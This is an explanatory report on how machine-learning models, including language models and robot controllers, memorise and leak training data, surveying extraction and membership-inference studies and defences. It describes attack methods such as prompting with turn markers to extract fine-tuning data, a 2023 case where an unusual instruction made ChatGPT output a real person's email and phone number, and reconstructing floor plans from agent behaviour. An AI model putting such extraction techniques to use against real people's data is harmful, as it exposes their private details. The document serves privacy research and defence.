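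The text that people rate may be a greater privacy risk than the ratings. The reward model takes the prompt and both replies as input, and the agent trains on the prompts. If this text comes from users' chats, any personal details in it enter training, even though the model never has to imitate them. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found traces of particular prompts in models after reinforcement learning. Training on human ratings plausibly leaves similar traces, but this is an inference, because the rewards in that study came from automatic checks.

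### Why models memorise some examples and not others

Repetition makes memorisation more likely, because each appearance of a text pushes the model's parameters in the same direction. Many passes over a small dataset have the same effect. The tile agent played a million games on fewer than 500 training boards, so it played each one more than 2,000 times on average. Pan and colleagues found an example of such memorisation in a navigation agent that had learned one map and kept following its old route after they removed every obstacle.

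Rare examples are at risk for a different reason. A model learns common phrases from many people's writing, so one more copy changes little. But it predicts an unusual sentence badly, and if no other example resembles that sentence, the model can improve only by storing something specific to it. Song and Raghunathan found that embedding models leaked a moderate amount of information about whether infrequent data had been in their training set.

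The number of contributors matters because it determines each person's share of the data. In the tile experiment, one participant wrote about 0.5% of the descriptions, a far larger share than anyone has in a dataset from millions of users. Larger models also have more parameters in which to store details, and Hartmann and colleagues link larger models to a greater capacity for memorisation.

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) gives a reason why developers may be unable to prevent memorisation of some data without making their models worse. It defines a labelled example's memorisation score by comparing a model trained with the example to one trained without it. The score is the first model's chance of giving the example the right label minus the second model's chance. If the chances are 95% and 15%, the score is 0.8.

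The argument concerns data with many rare types. Suppose 500 of 5,000 training examples are each the only one of their type. Some are flukes that will never recur, while others belong to types that will each make up about one in 5,000 future cases. The learner has no way to distinguish the two. If all 500 types did recur at that rate, they would account for 10% of future cases, and a model that ignored these single examples would do badly on all of those cases. The most accurate strategy is therefore to fit all 500 examples, including the flukes.

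This conclusion depends on the rare types being common when taken together. If most of the single examples are flukes, memorising them gains little. It also assumes that the model learns nothing about the rare types from other data, but a pretrained model may already know many of them. The argument also only requires the model to remember the right label for an example. The tile agent might need to remember that a scar-like pattern curves to the left, but not the month of the operation. A language model that learns to imitate the sentence cannot separate the two as easily, because the month is one of the words it has to predict.

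## How much human-written training text can be recovered from language models?

An agent built on a language model can reveal text from any stage of that model's training. Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, while contributors' instructions, demonstrations and ratings usually enter later, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Researchers have recovered very different amounts from each stage. The amounts also depend on what they count as recovery, because a model can produce someone's correct email address without having memorised it.

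### Personal details from pretraining

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had memorised some of its training examples, including personal information. But in the same year another group tried simple extraction techniques on a model trained on clinical notes and largely failed, as Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues recount in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025).

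Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, counted more carefully, using Pythia, a family of models whose pretraining data are public. They searched the data with automatic detectors, checked 1,750 of the results by hand, and confirmed 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify devices on the internet). They then gave each model up to 80 of the tokens that came just before each item and had the model generate the most probable token at each step.

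The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, completed 13.6% of the items exactly, while the smallest, with 160 million, completed 2.7%. The largest model completed about 20% of the email addresses but only 3 to 5% of the phone numbers, whose digits are harder to predict from the surrounding text. However, the models produced the correct area code about five times as often as the full number, and even a partial answer can be informative.

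An email address often contains its owner's name, so a model given the name in its prompt can guess the address. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that such guessing explains most of the reported leaks. They measured how much of the answer already appears in the prompt. In simplified form, they divided the length of the longest run of characters that the prompt and the answer share by the length of the answer. If the prompt contains "anna.berg" and the answer is "anna.berg@mail.com", they share 9 of the answer's 18 characters, so the overlap is 0.5.

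Luo and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters in 32 languages, using 100 tokens of the original text as the prompt. The largest model correctly completed 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The email addresses it got right had an average overlap of 0.90 with the prompt, compared with 0.50 for those it got wrong. When they counted only cases with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers came from prompts that already contained a nearly identical number, such as a fax line that differed in one or two digits.

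Subramani and colleagues did not control for overlap, so some of their 20% may be guesses. But a strict overlap limit would exclude any address that a model memorised but could also have guessed. One way around this problem is to give the model no name. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-J-6B, an open model with about six billion parameters, was prompted 5,000 times with a blank email header. Its replies contained an average of 374 distinct addresses that occur in the Enron corpus, a large collection of workplace emails that a US regulator released while investigating the energy company Enron. A few matches could still be luck, since a model that has learned a company's address format can combine it with common names.

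### Later training can bring details back

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, discarded every Enron email address that could be guessed by applying a standard pattern to the person's name, and sampled 200 of the rest. They also invented 100 employees with addresses that never appear in the corpus. A model that was just guessing well should sometimes have produced these invented addresses.

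When the researchers asked for the email addresses by name, DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, produced 31 of the 200 real ones and none of the decoys. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on 1,052 factual questions that contained no email addresses, after which it produced 74 of the real ones and still no decoys. Two smaller models went from 1 to 10 addresses and from 10 to 27. DeepSeek refused as often as before, so the extra training apparently made the addresses easier to retrieve rather than the model more willing to share them. A developer who checked only general ability and refusals before release would have missed the change.

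The reported figures come from the point in training where recall was highest, so they may overstate what a typical run produces. Zhang and Mireshghallah also describe their training questions as free of personal information, but one of their example questions is about a named person's birthday. The facts came from Wikipedia and the people are presumably public figures, but the training still rewarded the model for recalling details about named individuals. That task is closer to recalling email addresses than answering physics questions would have been.

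*Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from a controlled experiment that old training data is responsible. The researchers taught small models a set of Enron name and address pairs, then trained them on unrelated text until they recalled fewer of the pairs. Next they had each model guess addresses and fine-tuned it on the guesses it rated most probable. Across six models, this raised the share of the original addresses that could be recovered by 6 to 21 percentage points. In one comparison, the share rose from 42% to 63%, while the same procedure produced no gain in a matching model that had never seen the addresses. The method worked much less well after the researchers had deliberately trained the model to forget the pairs. It also worked much less well when the pairs were random, so it seems to rely partly on regularities in how people's addresses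 relate to their names.

Ordinary fine-tuning can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Borkar and colleagues inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each only once, and tested the model after every tenth of its training. Some addresses that they could not extract soon after the model saw them became extractable later, and these accounted for up to a third of the memorisation they found. Text that shared part of a name with the address usually triggered the change. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that stage of training, only 10 of 177 such addresses were still extractable.

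One person's risk thus depends partly on other people's data. In the same study, adding more addresses to the training set increased extraction of other addresses by as much as 7.5 times, and removing some people's addresses exposed those of others. A company that fine-tunes an agent on customer emails could make a person's details from the pretraining data easier to extract, even if none of those details appear in the emails.

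Fine-tuning has also led commercial models to reproduce training text, although the text was published writing rather than private facts. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), GPT-4o normally responded to a plot summary with new prose that fitted the plot. After fine-tuning, it reproduced long passages of the actual book. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes a similar experiment that recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from ChatGPT through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Well-known books and articles probably occur many times on the web, so these results are weak evidence that fine-tuning could recover a phone number that appeared once.

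### Text written for fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, the model learns to produce only the response, so a personal detail in the prompt serves mainly as a cue. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested whether models memorize such details anyway. They fine-tuned models on 26,306 discharge summaries from a Munich hospital. The models had to write a follow-up plan, so patients' and doctors' names were in the input but not in the target output.

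The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens that preceded a name, plus the name's first letter. A Llama model with one billion parameters produced the right name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after it. Both totals covered only 15 distinct names, so the model mostly repeated a few names more often. Without the first letter, it was right once before fine-tuning and once after. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the number of correct names fell from 83 to 48. Fine-tuning can evidently make a model more likely to output details that it was never supposed to, but the effect here was small and inconsistent. The results before fine-tuning also show how many names a model can guess correctly.

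Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, looked for whole training examples. They needed models with published data from the later training stages, and few companies publish this data. They chose two open models. To study fine-tuning, they used OLMo 2, which has 939,000 published instruction examples, and to study reinforcement learning, they used Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained on mathematical questions.

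Chat models use markers to show where each speaker's turn begins, and developers usually introduce these markers only in the later stages of training. Barbero and colleagues gave OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn. The model then tended to write a question of the kind it had seen in fine-tuning, often followed by an answer. They generated a million such texts with the 13-billion-parameter version and used embeddings to find the training example most similar to each one. They counted a text as memorised if its similarity score was at least 0.95 (the maximum is 1), a threshold they chose by hand after reading examples at different scores.

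Most earlier studies compared the strings of characters instead. A common measure counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, *d*, and divides by the length of the longer text:

similarity = 1 − *d* / (length of the longer text)

Almost none of 100,000 generated texts reached the string similarity of 0.9 usually required to count as memorised. But this measure missed some obvious copies. For example, OLMo 2 reproduced an arithmetic question and its correct answer but changed several of the wrong options. The string similarity was 0.699, while the embedding similarity was 0.986. Barbero and colleagues conservatively estimate that string matching undercounts the extractable data by at least a factor of ten.

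Some examples were much easier to recover than others, especially those with similar text in earlier training or many variants in the fine-tuning data. To test the recovered text's value, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 generated examples instead of the originals. It scored close to the original model on most benchmarks, but its score on an instruction-following test was 0.50, down from 0.66.

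For a company that wants to keep its dataset secret, a close imitation may be as bad as a copy. For privacy, the harm depends on the kind of information. If a model gets one digit of a phone number wrong, the embedding may barely change, but the number no longer belongs to the same person, so string matching is the better test. A contributor's account of an illness is different, because someone who knows them could recognise it in a paraphrase that shares few exact phrases with the original. Counting only exact strings could miss many leaks of this kind. A high embedding score also can't show by itself that a model memorised an example. A model that has learned what school mathematics questions look like may write one that closely resembles a training question by chance, particularly when there are 939,000 training questions.

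This doubt applies much less to the reinforcement-learning result. Barbero and colleagues generated 100,000 texts with Open-Reasoner-Zero and found some of its training questions word for word, including one about dividing polynomials. This surprised them, because reinforcement learning rewards the model for its answers, not for reproducing the questions. They compared the model with Qwen 2.5, the model it was trained from, and found that reinforcement learning had made many of the training questions more probable. For some, the probability rose from about 10⁻¹¹, or once in 100 billion attempts, to about 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000. The researchers do not know what causes the increase.

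These experiments covered only open models, and the data were mostly mathematics and general instructions rather than facts about people. The method does not work directly on models offered only through a company's own service, because the company inserts the turn markers itself. But a prompt that a contributor writes for reinforcement learning may still be recoverable from the model, even if the developer discards every written answer.

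### Do ratings and rewards leak less than imitation?

In theory, a model should retain less of a contributor's text when it is trained with rewards than when it is trained to imitate the text. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a small Google model, Gemini Nano-1, and 6,554 computer-generated Python examples. About half contained a line that opens a file, and in 1,489 of these the researchers inserted a file path containing an invented person's name, as a stand-in for personal information. They counted an example as memorised only if the trained model reproduced the text almost exactly and a control model that had not seen the examples did not.

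The researchers used the examples in three ways. First, they trained the language model directly on the text. Second, they trained a reward model on the examples and used it to score the language model's attempts during reinforcement learning. In this case, the language model received the beginnings of the examples as prompts, but not the lines it was meant to complete. Third, they used Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to favour the preferred text.

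| How the examples entered training | Ordinary code memorised | Invented personal paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning (Gemini Nano-1) | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning (Gemini Nano-1) | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning with IPO (Gemma 2B and 7B) | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

Using a reward model kept nearly all of the text from leaking. IPO did not, at least for ordinary code, because it trains on the preferred text itself. A contributor who clicks on the better of two replies could not tell which method the developer uses. However, the IPO figures come from different models, and the low rate for personal paths shows that the risk also varies with the data.

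Reinforcement learning did not reliably remove text that a model had memorised. Pappu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the examples, identified 319 that it had memorised, and then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model that had not seen them. Of these, between 43% and 47% remained memorised. The invented personal paths appeared in 54.8% of completions before reinforcement learning and in 12.6% to 54.8% afterwards, depending on how strongly the training penalised the model for moving away from its starting point.

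They also tested the prompts used in reinforcement learning, as Barbero and colleagues later did. Fewer than 0.5% were memorised after 70 passes over the data, and the rate stayed below 1% in larger models. These low rates are compatible with the word-for-word questions recovered from Open-Reasoner-Zero. If a company trained on 100,000 user prompts, a rate of 0.5% would mean 500 were memorised.

The reward model can retain more than it passes on. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on two collections of human preferences, with 57,900 and 137,000 pairs of replies. They made 25 overlapping subsets of each collection, with every pair in 20 of them, and trained a reward model on each subset. Their memorisation score for a pair, much like Feldman's, is the average probability that models trained on the pair picked the contributor's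 preferred reply, minus the average for models not trained on it.

The reward models mostly memorised pairs where the contributor had strongly preferred one reply, although these should have been the easiest to judge without memorisation. They also learned details of how the researchers had collected the data. In one dataset, they memorised which of 21 chatbots had written a reply, apparently from its style. In the other, they memorised the preferences of people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment that aimed to include more people with less education.

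Verhoeven and colleagues did not test whether any of this reached a chatbot trained with the reward model, so their results do not contradict those of Pappu and colleagues. Outsiders can observe a private reward model only through its effect on the agent. If the developer publishes the reward model, anyone can query it with a contributor's prompt and two replies, and the score may reveal more about that contributor than the agent would.

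Many current agents also learn from verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In *From Representation to Readout*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared this form of reinforcement learning with imitation on the same data. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 64 mathematics problems and held out another 64. A standard membership test, based on how well the model predicted the written solutions, had an AUC of 0.49 before training, 0.66 after one pass of imitation and 0.91 after two. After a similar amount of reinforcement learning, the AUC was still 0.49, because the reward did not use the written solutions.

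Training still affected the model's answers, although measuring only how well it predicted the solutions would not have revealed this. Its accuracy on the 64 training problems rose from 14.1% to 17.0%, while its accuracy on the others fell from 13.2% to 8.8%. With so few problems, the size of this gap is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 0.8 to 15.9 percentage points).

*Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* describes a test designed to detect whether a question was used in a model's reinforcement learning. The auditor has the model answer the question several times before and after this training, and measures how much its success rate and choice of words have changed. On mathematics problems, the test had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.84 in the main experiments, while 13 versions of older tests scored between 0.50 and 0.65. At a false-positive rate of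 0.1%, the new test identified 7 to 15% of the training questions, and the older tests identified at most 1.6%.

This looks much worse for privacy than Dai's 0.49, but Dai and colleagues trained for the equivalent of only two passes over the data, whereas a full run in the audit lasted 60. The audit's test was close to guessing early in training and improved as the model began to do better on the training questions than on others. It worked best on questions that the model learned to solve during training, with an AUC of 0.77 to 0.94, compared with 0.49 to 0.55 on questions that the model could already solve. The auditor also needs the model's parameters, a copy from before reinforcement learning, and, for the best results, some questions whose membership is already known. Few contributors have access to any of these.

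Training on rewards exposes much less of a contributor's wording than training by imitation does, but it can still reveal that a particular prompt was in the training data. This might matter if the prompt is a user's question about leaving a violent partner and someone already suspects who wrote it, but it would not matter for a textbook algebra problem.

### The dispute over membership inference

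Researchers disagree about how much membership tests can reveal about large language models, especially their pretraining data. Borkar and colleagues studied extraction partly because membership tests, which work on image classifiers, often fail on language models. Luo and colleagues tried eight tests on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses and found results close to guessing in every language. They conclude that memorisation of personal information is far more limited than earlier work suggested.

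Tests of whether a passage was in the training data can be expected to be weak, because a pretraining dataset is so large that one passage has little influence on the model. Much web text is also repeated, so a passage that was not in the data may closely resemble one that was. Some positive results turned out to have a simpler explanation. If the training passages are all older than the comparison passages, a test can separate the two groups by the events they mention, without using the model.

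Dai and colleagues accounted for this problem in a stronger test. They examined the model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer computes while processing a text, instead of its outputs. They trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the text was in the training data, and compared it with another that used only the words of the text. For pretraining data, the first classifier reached an AUC of 0.78, well above the second. On two sets of data used in the later training of a different model, it reached only 0.55 and 0.61.

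The result shows that a model can contain evidence of membership that tests of its outputs miss. The attack is not easy, because the attacker needs the model's parameters and texts with known membership to train the classifier. Dates might also explain the result, since the pretraining texts came from before a cut-off date and the others from after it. The comparison classifier makes this less likely, but it may not catch every difference between old and new texts.

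Extraction can also succeed when membership tests perform poorly. As in the example of the 100 odd descriptions, a test can score close to 0.5 on average while a few people's data are badly exposed. Zhang and Mireshghallah could extract only 31 of their 200 addresses from DeepSeek before the extra training, and an average over all 200 would mostly reflect the addresses that the model had not retained.

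### Cases with real people and working credentials

Researchers have obtained real people's details from commercial systems. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues used an unusual instruction to make ChatGPT stop responding as it normally would in a chat, and it output training text that included a real person's email address and phone number. The same year, Yizhan Huang and colleagues tested code-completion tools on public files from which they had removed the credentials (passwords and keys that give access to a computer service). The tools filled in some of the missing credentials, two of which still worked. Both teams were looking for leaks, so their results do not show how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

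Most screenshots of a chatbot giving out someone's phone number are weak evidence that the number came from training text. Many chatbots and agents can search the web, and repeating a number just read on a public page is a retrieval problem rather than a leak from training.

The details may also be invented. *On the Privacy of LLMs* points out that a model asked to continue "please send an email to" almost always writes something in the form of an address, whether or not the address exists. The paper therefore counts only addresses found in the training data. When Zhang and Mireshghallah asked DeepSeek to list Enron addresses without naming anyone, about 82% of its answers were in the corpus, both before and after the extra training. The rest looked just as plausible, and someone without the corpus could not have told which were which.

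A phone number that a model invents can still belong to somebody, who may then get calls from strangers. Those calls harm the person even though the model never trained on their number, and removing their data from the training set would not have prevented them. A credential is easier to check because it either gives access or doesn't, but using one without permission may be illegal. Researchers can ask the owner to test it, or test only credentials that they can check harmlessly. Often only the person concerned can confirm a private fact such as a diagnosis, and only the developer can check whether it was in the training data.

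## Can an agent's actions reveal its training data when it says nothing?

A robot arm that clears a table outputs only movements, so it cannot recite an email address. But it learned from demonstrations that people recorded, sometimes in their own homes or workplaces, and its movements may depend on those particular recordings. Researchers looking for such traces have mostly tested whether a recording was in the training data, though a few have recovered information about its contents.

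### A membership test for robots

In *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues fine-tuned three models on LIBERO, a public benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks that comes in four sets. For each set, they trained on half of the demonstrations (190 to 226) and kept the other half for comparison. A demonstration is a series of steps, each with a camera image, the written instruction and the recorded movement.

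One of their tests measures action error. The attacker gives the model the image and instruction from one step and compares the movement it generates with the recorded one:

score = −(|â₁ − a₁| + |â₂ − a₂| + … + |â_d − a_d|)

Here a is the recorded movement, a list of d numbers that control the arm, and â is the movement that the model generates. If the recorded movement is (0.20, 0.10, 0.00) and the model generates (0.25, 0.10, −0.05), the absolute differences add up to 0.10 and the score is −0.10. A score close to zero suggests that the model trained on this step. The attacker scores a whole demonstration by averaging the scores of its steps.

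Two other tests look only at how steadily the robot moves. The attacker shows the model all the images from a demonstration in order and measures how much each generated movement differs from the one before:

smoothness = −average size of (â_t − â_{t−1})

curvature = −average size of (â_t − 2â_{t−1} + â_{t−2})

If one of the numbers goes from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.3, it contributes 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0 to the curvature, because it changes by 0.1 each time. The idea is that a model may reproduce a familiar demonstration more steadily than an unfamiliar one. These tests don't use the recorded movements, but the attacker still needs the recorded images and the instruction.

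The remaining tests need the probabilities that the model assigns to possible movements, which someone watching a robot cannot see. The likelihood test measures the probability that the model assigns to the recorded movement. The confidence test measures how strongly the model favours its own choice, whether or not it matches the recording.

The table gives each test's AUC, averaged over the four sets, for two of the models.

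| Test | What the attacker needs besides the images | OpenVLA, one step | π0-fast, one step | OpenVLA, whole demonstration | π0-fast, whole demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action error | Instruction, recorded movements | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Smoothness | Instruction | – | – | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Curvature | Instruction | – | – | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Likelihood | Instruction, recorded movements, probabilities | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
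| Confidence | Instruction, probabilities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Confidence with a generic instruction | Probabilities | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

These scores are far higher than the near-guessing results that researchers usually get for the pretraining data of language models. Even when the action-error test wrongly flagged only 1% of non-training steps, it caught 70% of OpenVLA's training steps. The third model, π0.5, generates movements differently but gave similar results, with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95 for single steps and almost 1 for whole demonstrations.

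The smoothness test is much less general. It was nearly perfect on OpenVLA but scored only 0.53 to 0.62 on π0.5, about as badly as on π0-fast. An attacker without the recorded movements would therefore have learned little from the motion of two of the three models.

### Why the models remembered so much

Repetition probably explains much of the result. On one of the LIBERO sets, OpenVLA trained on 216 demonstrations for 25,000 updates of 128 examples each, or 3.2 million examples in total. If a typical demonstration had 150 steps, it trained on each step about 100 times.

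Peng and colleagues also measured how the leak developed during this training. Before fine-tuning, the action-error test had an AUC of 0.50, so it detected no existing difference between the two halves of the data. After 1,000 updates, or about four passes over the data on the same assumption, the AUC was 0.80 and the robot succeeded at 60% of its tasks. By 3,000 updates the AUC was 0.91. It later levelled off at 0.92 to 0.93, while the success rate settled at around 70%. Stopping after 1,000 updates would have lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points and still left most of the leak.

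OpenVLA also seems to have learned these tasks narrowly. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that OpenVLA, trained on standard LIBERO, succeeded at 15.6% of 10,030 altered versions of the benchmark's tasks. Its success rate was 23.0% when the wording of the task changed and 0.8% when the camera view changed. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) had already called the usual LIBERO evaluation misleading because a model can do well by memorising.

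Several newer models succeed at around 70% of the altered tasks, and models that rely less on memorised scenes might leak less. Peng and colleagues did not test those newer models, but they did test π0.5, which its developers presented as generalising to new environments. Its training demonstrations were about as easy to identify as OpenVLA's.

When the attacker replaced the original instruction with "What action should the robot take?", OpenVLA's AUC on the confidence test fell from 0.84 to 0.50. The simpler explanation is that the new instruction did not specify the task, rather than that the signal depended on the contributor's exact words. A better test would use a paraphrase, such as "place the mug in the basin" for "put the cup in the sink". If the signal disappeared, the model would have memorised something about the wording; otherwise, it would be responding to the task. Peng and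 colleagues did not test a paraphrase, nor did they report the action-error test with a generic instruction.

### What an attacker would learn

In every version of the membership test, the attacker already has the images from the demonstration, such as pictures of someone's kitchen, and learns only whether the developer trained on them. Someone who only watches a robot work has no recording to check, so they cannot run this test.

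The answer can still be sensitive, as in the study of people with a rare disease. If a nursing robot was trained only on data from patients at one clinic, a match would reveal that a patient received care there. But the test may often be more useful to contributors than to people who want to harm them. A worker who kept a copy of a demonstration could test whether a company had trained on it after promising not to.

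The near-perfect results for whole demonstrations are also less precise than they look. Peng and colleagues report how many training demonstrations each test identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but they had only 100 demonstrations from outside the training data, so the figure is the number identified without a single false alarm among those 100. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, an auditor who checked 10,000 recordings that a company had never used would make about 300 false accusations. The single-step results are more precise because they used 10,000 steps from outside the training data, although many of those steps came from the same demonstrations and were therefore similar.

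These results all come from fine-tuning on small sets of simulated tasks. Peng and colleagues left out pretraining because of its cost. A model that sees each of a million demonstrations once would probably retain less about any one of them. A household that trains its own robot on 50 demonstrations is much closer to the experiment's conditions.

### Attempts to hide the signal

Peng and colleagues tried five defences on OpenVLA, none of which required retraining it. Adding random noise to the robot's movements or rounding them reduced the leak but made the robot much worse at its tasks, since an arm needs precise movements to pick things up. Altering the camera images hurt its performance similarly.

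Dropout offered the best compromise between privacy and task success. It randomly switches off some of the network's internal values while the robot is working, so the same image no longer produces exactly the same movement. This lowered the AUC of the action-error test to 0.72, while the robot still succeeded at 67% of its tasks. Choosing movements at random according to the model's probabilities, instead of always taking the most probable one, kept success at 72 to 74% but lowered the AUC only to 0.85.

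Even at an AUC of 0.72, the defence may give little protection, because the figure appears to be for single steps and an attacker can combine many. If the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, averaging the scores from ten independent steps would raise the AUC from 0.72 to about 0.97. Real steps are not independent, and averaging barely helped against π0-fast, so the gain could be smaller. An attacker who can query the model freely could also submit the same image many times and average out the randomness that dropout adds. Peng and colleagues describe their work on defences as preliminary and do not report a test against such an attacker.

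Developers also need to test the robot's movements directly. OpenVLA rounds each number in a movement to one of a fixed set of values. When the number of possible values was increased from 64 to 512, the AUC of the likelihood test fell from 0.91 to 0.76, but that of the action-error test stayed between 0.90 and 0.93. A developer who checked only the model's probabilities would have wrongly concluded that the change improved privacy.

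### Recovering a floor plan

Earlier work on reinforcement-learning agents gave evidence that actions can reveal more than whether a particular example was in the training data. In 2019, Pan and colleagues trained navigation agents on 20 invented floor plans, each a 7 × 7 grid, and then tried to reconstruct each plan from the agent's choices. The agents sensed only the distance to the nearest obstacle in eight directions.

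The attack starts with random floor plans. For each one, the attacker works out how an ideally trained agent would move and counts the positions where that agent's choices match the real agent's. The attacker keeps the plans with the most matches, combines pairs of them, and randomly changes a few cells to produce the next generation. After many generations, the best plan had on average 95.83% of its cells right, or about 47 of 49.

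Even random plans match many of the cells, because most plans share features such as large open areas. Trying random plans for about the same length of time and keeping the best match got 68.55% of the cells right. The 95.83% was also for agents that revealed the probability of every possible move. When agents revealed only the move they chose, which is closer to what an onlooker would see, the figure was 89.55%, compared with 61.31% for random plans.

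The experiment favoured the attacker, who knew the goal's location, the reward for each outcome and that walls were one cell thick, and could find out what the agent would do anywhere in the building. It also helped that each agent had trained on a single floor plan until it stopped improving. Pan and colleagues expected the attack to be almost impossible against an agent that had learned to find a route in any building, because its choices would not depend on one memorised map.

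They also tried to identify which version of a simulated robot or road an agent had trained on, by checking how well it performed with each of five to nine candidates. They were right 81 to 94% of the time, compared with 11 to 20% for random guessing. Choosing from a short list is much easier than reconstructing a map from nothing, and a real attacker may well have such a list, such as six apartments where a robot might have trained.

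### Recordings, rewards and gradients

Later studies of reinforcement learning tested whether an agent's actions reveal which individual recordings it was trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) used simulated robots that learn to hop, run or walk from recorded attempts. The attacker trains similar robots on other recordings, keeping track of which recordings each robot learned from, and uses these examples to train a classifier. The classifier compares a robot's movements with a candidate recording and estimates whether the recording was in its training data.

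The classifier was right more than 84% of the time for single recordings and more than 97% for groups, which had 50 recordings each in the main experiments. Groups matter for privacy because a contributor usually provides more than one recording. Longer recordings improved both the attack and the robots' performance, so better performance went with a larger leak, as it did with OpenVLA. However, computer programs generated all the recordings, and people's demonstrations might be easier or harder to tell apart.

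Data owners can use the same approach to find out whether someone has trained on their dataset without permission. In *ORL-AUDITOR*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict the total future reward that follows each action in the dataset. They then record the suspect agent's actions in situations from the dataset, and check whether the predicted rewards for those actions resemble those of agents they have trained on the same data. The audit was over 95% accurate, with false-positive rates below 2.88%. Slight noise in the suspect agent's actions made little difference. Stronger noise hid more of the evidence but also made the agent perform worse, especially at complex tasks.

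Rewards can be private too, for example when they come from people's ratings. In *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021) tried to work out the rewards in 24 small grid worlds from the behaviour of trained agents. They trained the agents with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how much any one record can change the result. The reconstructed rewards were equally far from the real ones at every noise level, and the researchers concluded that these methods do not protect rewards. But the reconstruction may have been poor even without noise, because many different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. In that case, adding noise would not make it much worse.

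*Privacy Risks in Reinforcement Learning for Household Robots* (Li, Ding and Zhao, 2023) describes a leak during training. Some developers keep private data on each robot and have it send only gradients, the calculated changes to the model's parameters, to a central server. Li and colleagues started with random noise in place of an image and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same gradient as the real data. In simulations of 120 room layouts, they recovered both the robot's actions and images of the rooms. The method works most directly when each gradient comes from a single example. Whoever runs the server could attempt this, but a visitor watching the trained robot could not, because its movements don't reveal the gradients.

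### When the movement itself is private

Some robots come close to replaying their training data. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, studied a popular type of robot controller that generates movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers. They trained one to pick up a cup, using 30 demonstrations with the cup in different places, and measured how closely each new movement followed an old one:

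similarity = 1 − d₁ / d₁₂

Here d₁ is the distance between the new movement and the closest training movement, and d₁₂ is the distance between that training movement and the second-closest one. An exact replay scores 1, and a movement halfway between the two scores 0.5. When the researchers placed the cup between two training positions, the robot nearly always repeated one of the recorded movements. A robot that had learned a general skill should have blended them. This one repeated a recorded movement even when the researchers showed it a picture of a cat or a dog.

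A robot that closely copies a recorded movement reveals more than membership inference would, because anyone watching can see roughly what was recorded. Reaching for a cup reveals almost nothing about the person, but a demonstration of how someone helps a disabled relative out of bed could be sensitive, and a near replay would preserve much of it.

A 2025 paper by He and colleagues describes memorisation as a privacy problem in image generators but an advantage in robots, because it works well with little data. They built a simpler controller that stores the movements recorded in the training data and looks up the one that best fits the current image. For fairly small datasets, it performed as well as the original with less than 1% of the memory. Anyone who copies such a controller also copies the recorded movements. The researchers expected larger datasets to produce more genuine generalisation,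 but thought this was still out of reach for robots.

A robot can also reveal a preference it was supposed to learn. Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, point out that if someone teaches a robot to cook their way, the next person to use it can see what it makes. For example, a robot that always leaves out pork might reveal its owner's religion. The observer needs no recording or statistical test, and securing the training data would not prevent this.

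Christie and colleagues tie each person's preferences to a key, such as a password. The key determines a set of numbers that rescale values inside the network, and without the right key the robot behaves as it did before it learned anyone's preferences. This works only if the robot can tell its users apart and they keep their keys secret. It also hides nothing from a guest who watches the owner use the robot. The researchers say their method mimics encryption, but real encryption could make the robot up to ten million times slower.

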